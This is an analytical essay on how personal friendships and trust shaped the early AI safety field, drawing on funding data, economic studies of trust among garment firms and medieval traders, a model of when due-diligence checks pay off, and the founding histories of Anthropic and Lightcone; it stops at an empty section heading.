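# Personal trust and fast coordination in early AI safety

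## Who belonged to the network, and what did they trust each other about?

AI safety is research, policy work and organizing aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems. It began around 2000 with a handful of people and stayed small for most of the next two decades. Many of the people who built it knew each other personally, and a large share of them lived in or near Berkeley and San Francisco, often as housemates and friends as well as colleagues. A common argument is that these ties gave the young field an unusual advantage because its members could found organizations, move money and hire quickly, relying on a friend's word instead of contracts, applications and background checks. A high-trust network is a group whose members act on each other's word in this way.

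### Two communities and one field

Most of the early members came to AI safety through one or both of two communities. One was the rationalist community, which gathered around LessWrong and the blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky had written before he started the site in 2009. LessWrong hosted essays and discussion about how to reason well. Yudkowsky had argued since the early 2000s that hostile AI could destroy humanity, so people who came for the essays on reasoning also encountered that argument.

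Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the early movement focused largely on malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation, and only later put risks from AI near the top of its list. It then became the main source of money for AI safety.

A Bloomberg Businessweek article, *Silicon Valleys Obsession With the AI Apocalypse*, describes rationalists and effective altruists as distinct but overlapping groups that grew up on online forums, clustered in the Bay Area and began to sketch out AI safety there. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* shows some of this overlap among the 813 respondents who identified as EA members and gave enough data. LessWrong was one of the three most common places where they had first heard of the movement. More of them lived in the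 Bay Area than anywhere else, and Yudkowsky's institute ranked fourth among the charities they gave to.

These rankings probably overstate LessWrong's importance. LessWrong advertised the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can, an EA group whose members pledge a tenth of their income, did not email it to its members. One critic thought the survey might have oversampled LessWrong readers by as little as 5 to 10% or as much as a factor of three. The survey therefore shows that a good number of people belonged to both communities, but not what share of either they made up. Most effective altruists were also not focused on AI at that point, and the respondents' most popular cause was poverty.

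### The early field, 2000 to 2022

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It moved to the Bay Area in February 2005 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford in 2005. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to these two men and to their treatment of advanced AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future.

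EA organizations and donors arrived in the following decade. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates MIRI's closer collaboration with both communities to the same year. In 2015, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought the subject to mainstream attention. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million that year, and its grants paid for many small technical projects. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

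Two sources can be used to roughly estimate AI safety funding over time. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) adds up the budgets of organizations that worked explicitly on the risk from machine superintelligence. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* uses earlier estimates and the grant databases of the large EA funds.

| Year | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
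|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending, almost all of it at FHI and MIRI | AI Impacts |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Spending across the field | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Spending across the field | AI Impacts |
| 2019 | About $40 million | EA spending on AI safety | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2022 | About $117 million | Grants from four funds, added together | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |

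The total for 2022 consists of $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The Future Fund's share is uncertain because its money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November, and some of the promised grants may never have been paid. The early figures also include estimates of company spending, while the 2022 total leaves companies out, so the two aren't directly comparable. Even with generous allowances for these problems, funding grew by a factor of several dozen in eight years.

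Headcounts are less reliable, and the best figure for 2015 is probably a recollection. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated about 50 full-time researchers for that year. A reader who had been around at the time replied that he would have guessed at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI, and its author agreed that 50 was too high. The model assumed that each organization had been its present size since its founding, which inflates the early numbers.

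Staff figures from the following year fit the lower estimate. At the end of 2016, according to AI Impacts, MIRI had the largest technical group with seven research fellows, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each. FHI's staff and the academics on small grants come on top of that. For 2022, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives about 300 people in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. These numbers rest on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and, by the author's own description, an intuitive guess for each organization. (His total for 2025 is about 1,100.)

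In 2015 the word "network" could cover nearly everyone who worked full time on AI safety, because thirty people can all know one another. By 2022 there were four hundred, too many for most of them to know one another, so the word could only mean a core of people with many ties among themselves, surrounded by others who knew one or two of its members.

The field and the circle of friends overlapped but were never quite the same. In 2014 the work was split about evenly between MIRI in Berkeley and FHI in Oxford, so about half of it happened some 5,000 miles from the Bay Area. Two years later AI Impacts counted more than 50 organizations with explicit AI safety programs, and an academic could work on a Future of Life Institute grant without taking part in Berkeley's social life. Conversely, LessWrong's *2014 Survey Results* covers 1,503 respondents, the great majority of whom cannot have had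 jobs in AI safety. Moving to the Bay Area did not guarantee a place in the circle. Some who came for the community complained that it amounted to a few well-connected people whose time everybody wanted.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarizes criticism from scholars outside the field, who say that its close ties to effective altruism and rationalism made it ideologically uniform and excluded views from outside the in-group.

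### Why colleagues became friends

Partly because housing in Berkeley is expensive, members of the community commonly lived in shared houses or flats of three to nine people. The houses had spare rooms for visitors, and in some of them residents held regular dinners where newcomers met people already working in the field.

Workshops also brought people into the network. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning techniques, reported in 2017 that 29% of the participants whose expected impact on the world it judged to have increased had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the other participants. CFAR may have counted the move itself toward that judgment, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the workshops made anyone more useful. But it does show that a workshop could lead people to move, which changed whom they saw every day.

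Shared offices later did the same. By the summer of 2022, about 140 people had access to Lightcone, a shared workspace in downtown Berkeley, and about 40 worked there in a given week. Constellation, a second workspace nearby, housed staff from MIRI and other research organizations alongside staff from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, so grantmakers shared a building with people who lived on grants. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, coworkers or lovers in the same office or at a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models). The outlet has its own tie to the network, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

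The subject also brought people together. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded researchers who worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared the reaction to the suspicion people feel toward someone recruiting for a religion. Someone with this worry could discuss it seriously with very few people and would naturally spend time with them.

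More importantly for trust, the strangeness of the early concern made voicing it what an economist would call a costly signal, an act that reveals something about a person because it would not be worth faking. A computer scientist who told colleagues in 2010 that AI might end humanity risked some of his reputation. He also had little to gain by pretending, since the whole field spent only $1.75 million even in 2014, so other members could reasonably infer that he meant it.

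This inference has limits, though. Friends, a room in a shared house and a sense of purpose are rewards too, and a lonely person might profess a belief to get them, perhaps without noticing. Later, when more than $100 million a year was on offer, declaring a fear of AI could start a career, so it became weaker evidence of what a person cared about. Even when people had the least to gain from it, the declaration was no evidence that they kept honest accounts or could run a payroll.

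### Honesty, competence and shared goals

Observers agree that trust mattered in this community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found close-knit networks and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. The ethnographers studied mainly the community's public activities, such as its web forums, forecasting and prize competitions, so their work is only indirect evidence of what housemates knew about each other. The word "trust" in such descriptions covers at least three different expectations.

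To trust a person's honesty is to expect that she will tell the truth and not steal, even when nobody is looking. To trust her competence is to expect that she can do a particular job. This trust does not transfer well between jobs, since a gifted mathematician may be a bad manager. To trust that she shares one's goals is to expect that she wants the same outcome, and so will choose as one would have chosen oneself when something comes up that no agreement covers.

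Suppose a donor wants to pay for a summer research program and asks a researcher whether her housemate could run it. She has lived with him for two years. He pays his share of the bills, admits it when he breaks things, and turned down a better-paid job to work on AI safety. She says yes. But he has never managed staff or a budget, and the program fails in its third week because he did not arrange visas for half the participants. Everyone was honest and wanted the program to succeed. The donor mistook good evidence of the housemate's honesty and shared goals for evidence of his competence.

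A professional events manager in his place would be honest and competent. The visas would arrive on time and the accounts would balance. But she would not share the donor's goal. She has no particular view about AI, so when choosing between two applicants, she would take the one who is easier to accommodate, while the donor would have wanted the one with the more promising research idea.

The last combination, ability and commitment without honesty, is the most uncomfortable. A researcher runs the program well but overspends, and he hides this from the donor because he believes the truth would hurt AI safety. His commitment gives him a reason to lie. A community that selects members for commitment to an important goal should expect this to happen eventually, and evidence of commitment will not help detect it.

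People who live together learn a good deal about each other's goals, since they often discuss them, and something about each other's honesty, though mostly when the stakes are low. They learn little about each other's competence unless they have also worked together. Many friends in early AI safety had worked together, which is one reason a recommendation from inside the network could be worth more than a friend's recommendation usually is.

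### Three claims to test

Richard Ngo, a researcher in the field, briefly made the case for such networks in *Three intuitions about effective altruism* (2022). He wrote about EA as a whole and argued that no other group could move as much talent as quickly. He attributed this to a high concentration of talent, high trust, and a community small enough to coordinate easily. He expected these advantages to shrink as the movement took on larger projects. The essay is an insider's judgment and contains no measurements. Ngo also admitted that, despite its speed, the movement made much less difference during the covid pandemic than it should have.

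The argument contains three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- **The network was fast.** To test this, one needs dates, and something to compare them with: how long a grant, a hire or a new organization took here, and how long a similar one took among people who did not know each other.
- **Friendship caused the speed.** Ngo's own list shows the difficulty, because talented people in a small group might act quickly even as strangers. So might anyone whose donor is a single rich person with no board to consult. The claim needs cases in which a personal tie replaced a step that would otherwise have taken time.
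- **The speed was worth its price.** Here the evidence has to include what the quick decisions achieved, what a slower check would have caught, and who never got a hearing because no one in the network knew them.

A network can coordinate quickly for reasons unrelated to friendship, and friends can also help each other make bad decisions quickly.

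## How can friendship make joint action faster and cheaper?

Ngo built his case for the network around the "OODA loop", the American military strategist John Boyd's term for a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A fighter pilot, for example, sees what his opponent is doing, works out what it means, picks a response and carries it out, then starts again. Boyd argued that the side that completes this cycle faster gains an advantage, because the other side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

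In *Three intuitions about effective altruism*, Ngo applied the idea to whole societies. He wrote that large climate policies came only after decades of advocacy had raised public awareness, and that the process for changing vaccine regulations during covid was far too slow to make a difference. He blamed weak incentives inside powerful institutions and said people outside them couldn't gather talent, ideas and money quickly. He thought EA could. He knew of no other group that spread important new ideas as quickly, though he said a few might move money as flexibly.

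The advantages on Ngo's list help at different stages of the loop. When many able people work close together, a donor finds a suitable one sooner. In a small community, fewer people need to hear about a plan and agree to it. Trust matters mostly between deciding and acting, when the donor has chosen a project but still has to find out whether the person running it is honest, settle the terms and pay. Ngo did not explain how trust shortens that stage. Research on much older trades, in which merchants hand each other valuable goods with little more than a verbal promise, offers some answers.

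### What friends already know

A stranger who applies for a grant brings a CV and references he picked himself, and the donor has to spend time finding out everything else. A friend of the applicant already knows a good deal of it, because she has lived or worked with him for other reasons. Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, argued more generally that acquiring information takes effort, and that people can get it with less effort through relationships they keep up for other purposes.

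Knowledge of someone's character is most valuable where cheating leaves no proof. Uzzi (1996), in *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*, studied New York's garment trade, in which manufacturers send work to independent contractors. He spent 117 hours interviewing 43 people at 23 firms, whose annual sales ranged from $500,000 to $1 billion. One chief executive described sending out fabric for 500 garments and getting 480 back. The contractor might have stolen the other 20, but he could blame the trucker or claim that the original shipment was short, and nobody could establish the truth. A stricter contract would not have helped much, since a court would have had no better evidence, so the manufacturer needed a contractor who didn't steal.

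Friends can pass this kind of knowledge on by vouching for someone, telling a funder or employer from personal knowledge that the person is able and honest. Uzzi found that close business ties grew mainly out of referrals and earlier personal relationships. In one case, the head of a firm agreed to cut fabric for a manufacturer named Diana at 40 cents a garment, when the work was worth 80. He hardly knew her and had no contract or collateral from her, but Norman, a close business friend of both, had asked him to help her. Diana and her production manager confirmed the story in a separate interview and said the help had enabled her company to recover.

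Norman lent Diana his credibility and used up some of the goodwill the other man owed him. That goodwill had nothing to do with whether Diana was reliable. A funder who makes a grant on a friend's recommendation may similarly be acting on good evidence about the applicant or doing the friend a favor. An observer would find it hard to tell which, and the funder might too.

### Shared goals in place of contracts

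Strangers who sign a contract have to settle in advance what happens when something goes wrong, since neither can count on the other's goodwill. This takes time, and no contract covers everything. One of Uzzi's interviewees explained that when a manufacturer and supplier trust each other, the manufacturer doesn't simply refuse to pay for faulty fabric. He may find another use for it, such as a short jacket instead of a long one. Partners who trust each other solve problems as they come up, so they can start work before they have anticipated every one.

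Research is even harder to specify than a dress. A donor who pays for a year of work on AI safety cannot write the result into the agreement, because nobody knows it yet. If the first idea fails in the third month, a researcher who wants what the donor wants can drop it and try another without renegotiating. If the researcher only wanted the fee, the donor would need milestones and someone qualified to judge whether the researcher had met them.

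Garment firms, however, had four or five production runs a year, and at each one they could stay with a partner or switch. They could also inspect the finished dresses. Ngo noted that effective altruists get feedback on their work far less often than entrepreneurs do. Two friends in AI safety could therefore agree on a goal and work on it for years without ever finding out that one of them was bad at the work, or that they had meant different things by the goal.

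### Who hears the news first

Friends also tell each other things early. One manufacturer told Uzzi that he passed word of next season's best-selling designs only to his close contacts. A buyer he called heard the news early and, because she knew and believed him, could act on it at once. If a rival had told her a design was selling well, she would have had to check.

Another manufacturer planned to move all his production to Asia. He visited his close contractors nine months ahead to warn them, so that they could look for other work, and told the rest nothing. He risked the warned contractors neglecting his remaining orders, but one of them said he kept up the quality of his work in return. Uzzi treated the case as evidence that real attachment can outlast self-interest, because both sides went on cooperating after they knew the business would end.

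The contractors without a close tie lost the same customer and got no warning. Some of insiders' gain from private news is a real saving of effort, as when a phone call replaces a report, but the rest is a head start over people who would have used the news just as well.

### What a cheat stands to lose

Friends may also behave honestly because they would lose their friends if they cheated. Coleman's example was the wholesale diamond market in New York. A merchant there would let another merchant take a bag of stones, sometimes worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and examine it in private. No formal insurance protected the owner if the other merchant swapped some of the stones for inferior ones. The merchants belonged to a Jewish community in Brooklyn whose members commonly married each other and went to the same synagogues. A thief would have lost his family, neighbors and congregation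 as well as his trade. Coleman argued that without these ties, the merchants would have needed elaborate bonding and insurance, or would not have made the deals at all. He gave no figures on theft, so the example shows how the threat of losing these ties could keep people honest, but not how reliably it does.

The threat is possible only when a person's contacts also know each other, a condition Coleman called closure. If a man cheats one of his contacts, the victim can then warn the others, and they can all refuse to deal with him. A victim who doesn't know the others can only stop dealing with him herself. A group house in Berkeley whose residents also share an office has a lot of closure. A donor in New York who knows a single researcher in Berkeley has hardly any, however fond they are of each other, because the donor has nobody to warn.

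Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, used a simple game-theoretic model to examine a similar arrangement among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A trader in Old Cairo could save a lot by having an agent in Palermo sell his goods there, but the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Greif argued that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition whose members hired only each other as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member.

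*Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008) summarizes Greif's explanation of why a merchant would turn away an agent who had only cheated someone else. An honest agent expects work from the whole group for years to come, so modest pay is enough to keep him honest. A known cheat doesn't expect that work, so an employer would have to pay him more to make honesty worth his while. Each merchant therefore avoids the cheat to save money, and nobody has to organize a boycott.

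The condition under which honesty pays can be written in a simplified form:

G < V × δ / (1 − δ)

G is what the agent gains by cheating once, V is what he earns each year from the people who would drop him for it, and δ is what a dinar due next year is worth to him today. In an invented example, δ is 0.9 and the agent earns 20 dinars a year from each merchant, so each merchant's future business is worth 180 dinars to him. If he could steal 1,000 dinars and only the victim would drop him, he gains by stealing, but if ten merchants would drop him, he stands to lose 1,800 dinars and does better by staying honest.

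This holds only if the other merchants hear about the theft and believe it. If the chance that the other nine do so is only 40%, his expected loss falls to 828 dinars and stealing pays again. Stealing also pays if the sum within his reach grows to 5,000 dinars while his yearly earnings stay the same, so the fear of losing friends protects modest sums much better than large ones.

Edwards and Ogilvie doubted that the Maghribi traders met these conditions, or that the coalition existed at all. They relied on the same source as Greif, a mass of letters and other papers preserved in a storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. The traders used courts. The historian Moshe Gil, who published 818 of these documents, concluded that their partnerships generally rested on deeds drawn up by a court. The Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Many traders also did business with Muslims,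 who would not have feared a boycott by Maghribis. News traveled slowly, too. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to their brother in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders also did not always believe what they heard. One told his partner that he would never have joined him if he had listened to what people said.

Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts. He saw the disagreement as being over how much courts did to keep distant agents honest. By his count, the works Edwards and Ogilvie cited contained only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. In an earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), he had objected that most of their court examples came from settling dead traders' estates, which the law required anyway.

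Much of the argument concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Abūn complained in his letters that a former associate was ashamed to hear from him and that nobody would go into business with him. Edwards and Ogilvie took one of these letters to mean that he had faced the accusation in court. Greif answered that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any gathering place.

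The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. In the later journal version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements. Greif accepts that courts registered agreements and made cheating public. So reputation, backed by the law, probably helped to enforce agreements. In Berkeley, too, nobody depended on friendship alone, because a nonprofit had to file tax returns and a donor could sue.

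According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his circle of associates. A group that acts on rumor will ruin some innocent people, but waiting for proof gives up much of the speed that made informal punishment attractive.

General reputation was weaker among New York's garment firms than Uzzi had expected. One interviewee said manufacturers could "play hit-and-run for years" before their reputation caught up with them. The market was large, firms came and went, and people gave contradictory accounts of them. Some people who knew the truth kept it to themselves, including one who would not discuss his customers because he did not want competitors for their business. A particular person's word about a particular firm counted for much more than general reputation. Belonging to the same industry or movement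 did not produce closure by itself, and closure becomes harder to maintain as a group grows.

### Too many close ties

Uzzi also tested whether close ties helped firms survive. He used union records covering 484 contractors that made better-quality dresses, 125 of which failed in 1991. His interviewees had told him that concentrated business was a sign of a special relationship, so he measured how close a contractor was to its customers by squaring the share of its work that went to each manufacturer and adding up the results. A contractor that divided its work 40, 50 and 10% among three manufacturers scored 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.42. One with a single customer scored 1, and one with many small customers scored close to 0. He made a similar calculation for the manufacturers to see whether a contractor's customers had close ties of their own.

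Firms in networks of close ties had a better chance of surviving than firms that dealt with everyone at arm's length. Past a certain threshold, though, further closeness lowered that chance. Uzzi's explanation was that firms that trade only within a closed circle stop hearing about new methods and opportunities. Strong feelings can also override business sense. One chief executive said that a close partner who felt betrayed would stay in business "just long enough to get even".

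The records covered less than two years, and Uzzi acknowledged that they could not show which way the causation ran. Contractors may have survived because they had close ties, or manufacturers may have formed close ties with contractors that looked likely to survive. He controlled for age, size and location, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. He also measured survival rather than speed, so the evidence that trust sped up decisions comes from the interviews, in which people described relationships they valued.

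Uzzi (1997), in *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks*, again reported savings of time and the same threshold, and added that too much closeness leaves firms vulnerable to outside shocks. The paper again drew on fieldwork at 23 firms, so it is probably a second analysis of the same interviews and adds little independent support. But the danger of shocks is easy to see in a field with few donors, where an organization that depends on one friend's money is in trouble if that friend goes bankrupt.

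Research on networks also gives reason for caution. In *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, Burt reviewed the evidence and concluded that people gain more from connecting groups that otherwise have little contact (brokerage) than from closure within one group, although this depends on the circumstances. Even Coleman, who championed closure, warned that a community's strong norms can discourage unusual behavior that would have benefited everyone. A dress contractor in a closed circle might miss a fashion, but a young research field that doesn't yet know which of its ideas are right has more to lose by hearing only from people who already agree.

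### When is a check worth its cost?

Due diligence means checking a person's or organization's record, finances and claims before committing money or a job. Trust saves money when it lets a donor skip a check that would have cost more than it was worth. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the recipient is bad, meaning dishonest or unable to do the work, and d is the share of bad recipients that the check catches. L is the loss from funding a bad recipient. The cost of checking, c, includes anything lost while the project waits.

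In an invented example, a donor is considering a $100,000 grant. A check would cost $5,000 and catch half of all bad recipients, and a bad recipient would waste the whole sum. The break-even value of p is $5,000 / (0.5 × $100,000), or 10%. The table compares three situations.

| Chance of a bad recipient | Possible loss | Expected saving from a check | Cost of the check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
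| 2% | $100,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | Skip it |
| 15% | $100,000 | $7,500 | $5,000 | Check |
| 2% | $10 million | $100,000 | $5,000 | Check |

The first two rows contain the whole case for relying on friends. If 15% of strangers but only 2% of friends would turn out badly, the donor should check the strangers and pay the friends without checking. Skipping the check leaves him $4,000 ahead on each grant to a friend, and the friend gets the money sooner.

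In the third row the recipient is just as trustworthy as in the first, but the loss is a hundred times larger, so the break-even chance falls to 0.1%. Hardly anyone knows a friend well enough to tell a risk of one in fifty from a risk of one in a thousand, so friendship can't justify skipping a check that costs $5,000 when the possible loss is this large.

The donor also has to guess p, and friendship can mislead him. He may be right that there is only a 1% chance that his friend would steal, but overlook a 14% chance that the friend cannot manage a project. Together these risks put him in the second row, while he believes he is in the first. The value of p also changes over time, because once people learn that a donor never checks his friends, dishonest people have a reason to become his friends.

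Urgency also changes the answer. If the applicant will take another job unless the money arrives this week, and losing him would cost $15,000, then c rises to $20,000 and the break-even chance to 40%. A real deadline can therefore justify a lot of trust. But someone who wants to avoid questions can invent a deadline, and a donor who is proud of moving fast may not ask whether it is real.

Some of the loss may also fall on other people. Suppose a scandal over the $100,000 grant would do $1 million of damage to other organizations in the field. For the field as a whole, L is then $1.1 million, and a check is worth $11,000 even at a 2% risk. A donor who sensibly skips the check to save his own money is therefore making a poor decision for everyone else.

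By the same arithmetic, a single success or failure proves little. A donor who makes a hundred $100,000 grants to friends, each with a 2% risk of going bad, is right not to check them, since the checks would cost $500,000 and save about $100,000. On average, two of the grants will go bad, and critics will reasonably ask why nobody looked into them. Another donor who makes twenty unchecked grants of $10 million at the same risk has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures, and could then easily conclude that he is a good judge of character.

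## Which AI safety organizations were founded among friends, and how quickly?

People who start an organization together take a bigger risk on each other than a donor takes on a grantee, since they usually give up their jobs to do it. They also need to know more about each other, because co-founders who turn out to want different things can wreck an organization even if all of them are honest and able. Old friends already know much of this, so friendship should shorten the time it takes to get from an idea to a team, money and results.

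Dates alone can't show that friendship played a part. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million the same year it held its Puerto Rico conference with MIRI. That was quick, but a conference can introduce a donor to people he has never met, so the timing isn't evidence of friendship. There is better evidence of who knew whom, and for how long, at Anthropic and at Lightcone Infrastructure, which ran the shared offices in Berkeley.

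### The house in Glen Park

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier AI company, but it called itself an AI safety and research company when it announced its first funding (Anthropic, 2021). Its founders' ties go back at least to 2013. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, had by then discovered effective altruism through GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded. According to Infobae's *Los hermanos Amodei y la cultura singular que convirtió a Anthropic* (2026), which reports on a Wall Street Journal profile, Amodei's sister Daniela returned to San Francisco that year to work at the payments company Stripe. She moved into a shared house in Glen Park with her brother and Karnofsky, whom she later married. Over the years, more than half of Anthropic's founding team passed through the house.

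The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic* cites the New York Times as reporting that the physicist Jared Kaplan and the researcher Chris Olah, whom Dario Amodei had once tutored in math, were also housemates. With the Amodei siblings, they make four of the seven founders, so the two newspapers' accounts agree.

No organization came out of the house immediately. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had become friends with Daniela Amodei at Stripe and often visited the house. Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, which draws on interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that he tried and failed to recruit Dario Amodei and another housemate for OpenAI's founding team in 2015. Dario joined in mid-2016, after the quality of OpenAI's staff impressed him. Mint's *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires*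 instead credits his recruitment to a dinner with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

In early 2016, Brockman, Amodei and Karnofsky argued at the house about how to prepare the country for advanced AI. Brockman wanted to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. The other two doubted this was wise, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. The friends still went to work together. Years later, Brockman came to see the conversation as an early sign of a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. If he was right, friends talking at home had uncovered a disagreement about goals that a job interview could easily have missed.

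Working at OpenAI also let Anthropic's future founders see how good the others were at their jobs, which they had not learned from living together. Before Anthropic existed, members of its team had worked on GPT-3, a large language model, and on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they are trained on more data. In 2017, Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked for a spreadsheet of every employee's contributions, and between 10 and 20% of the staff of 60 then lost their jobs. One of them later co-founded Anthropic. A stranger might have counted the firing against that person, but the other founders evidently did not, which suggests that colleagues can know a lot about each other that a CV doesn't show.

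All seven founders had worked at OpenAI, but only four are known to have lived in the house. Working together could therefore explain the whole team, including Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, who joined without the house connection. Work and personal ties were hard to separate in practice, since colleagues at OpenAI called Dario Amodei's clique "the pandas", and he had worn a panda outfit to his sister's wedding to Karnofsky.

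The seven left OpenAI in December 2020 and launched Anthropic four weeks later, according to The New Indian Express. Other colleagues soon followed. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted at least nine former OpenAI employees at the company, besides the siblings, by early June 2021.

Four weeks is very fast, but it covers only the end of the process. People can plan a company before they resign, and these founders had spent years learning whether they could work together. It would be as reasonable to count from 2013, which would make the founding of Anthropic a seven-year project. As Coleman's argument would suggest, the founders did not have to get to know each other in December 2020, because they had already done so as housemates and colleagues.

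They also seem to have avoided a common quarrel over how to divide the company. The journalist Kevin Roose, who visited the company in 2023, recalled in NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026) that every co-founder held the same amount of equity. With an equal split, the seven didn't have to agree on what each of them was worth. Credit had been a sore point at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had felt that Altman played down his role. An equal split is only weak evidence of trust, though, because founders who barely know each other may choose one just to avoid an argument.

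### Anthropic's first investors

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funded AI safety through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the round. The other investors Anthropic named were former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit funder.

The New Indian Express describes Tallinn and Moskovitz as effective altruists. Moskovitz also funds Open Philanthropy, which Daniela Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, helped to found. Through that connection, Moskovitz could have learned a lot about the company with a single phone call, but no published account shows that he made one or that the marriage influenced his decision. Schmidt, who came from outside the rationalist and EA communities, also put in tens of millions of dollars.

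Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, led the second round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. Anthropic named five other investors. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research had all invested the year before, and Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh were Bankman-Fried's colleagues. FTX paid $500 million for nonvoting shares. If all of that went into this round, it was 86% of the total. The accounts of the deal do not mention a friendship between Bankman-Fried and the founders.

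Anthropic then had about 40 employees and no product. It produced research first, and SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported that the team had already produced several academic papers. Claude, its first commercial model, came out in March 2023, according to CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO*. The table shows the time from the founders' departure from OpenAI to each step.

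| Step | Date | Time since departure | Known personal ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | About January 2021 | 4 weeks | All seven founders were former colleagues, and four had shared a house |
| First $124 million | May 2021 | 5 months | Indirect, from the Amodeis through Karnofsky to Moskovitz |
| Next $580 million | April 2022 | 16 months | Three investors returned, but no friendship with Bankman-Fried is known |
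| Release of Claude | March 2023 | 27 months | Does not apply |
| Up to $6.45 billion from Google, Amazon and others | May to October 2023 | 29 to 34 months | None known |

An ordinary investor would have had trouble seeing why to invest in Anthropic in 2021 or 2022. Even in the spring of 2023, when the company had 150 employees, its business team was one man and perhaps a colleague. Roose wrote in his notes, "I do not know why you would invest in a company like this." People who shared the founders' fear of AI had a reason to invest that did not depend on profits. Shared goals may have sped up their decisions even if they were not the founders' friends.

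The founders' public record is a competing explanation for how quickly Anthropic raised money. They had helped build some of the best-known AI systems of the time, and anyone could read the papers. This explains Schmidt's investment more easily than personal ties do. Companies with no known friendship with the founders also acted quickly once Anthropic had a product. Within seven months of Claude's release, Google, Amazon and other investors had promised about nine times as much as the first two rounds had raised. If personal ties sped up Anthropic's funding, they probably did so mainly in its first two years, before it had released a product.

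### From a website to an office

Lightcone Infrastructure grew more slowly. Oliver Habryka founded a team in 2017 to revive LessWrong because he thought the failing website was holding the rationalist community back. By 2020 the team had begun building grantmaking software for Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helped them distribute more than $30 million. The team opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021. That October, *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (Habryka, 2021) announced a new name to match the wider range of work.

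Habryka wrote that he had talked to more than a thousand members of the community over those four years. This made him extremely well connected, but it doesn't show that he started Lightcone with friends. In his announcement, he identified Tallinn as a client and did not mention a friendship between them. Lightcone also recruited openly, with a public application form and salaries starting at $150,000. It is better described as the result of a community insider's long service than as an organization that a few friends founded quickly.

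The team hoped to gather a thousand people on a campus. When a reader asked for something similar in New York, a team member replied that there was plenty of useful work to do, but it was "a real challenge to find founding teams". The Bay Area was easier because it already had several organizations that could fill an office. The Lightcone Offices offer a rough test of whether founding teams form when people who care about the same problem work in the same building.

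### What the Lightcone Offices cost

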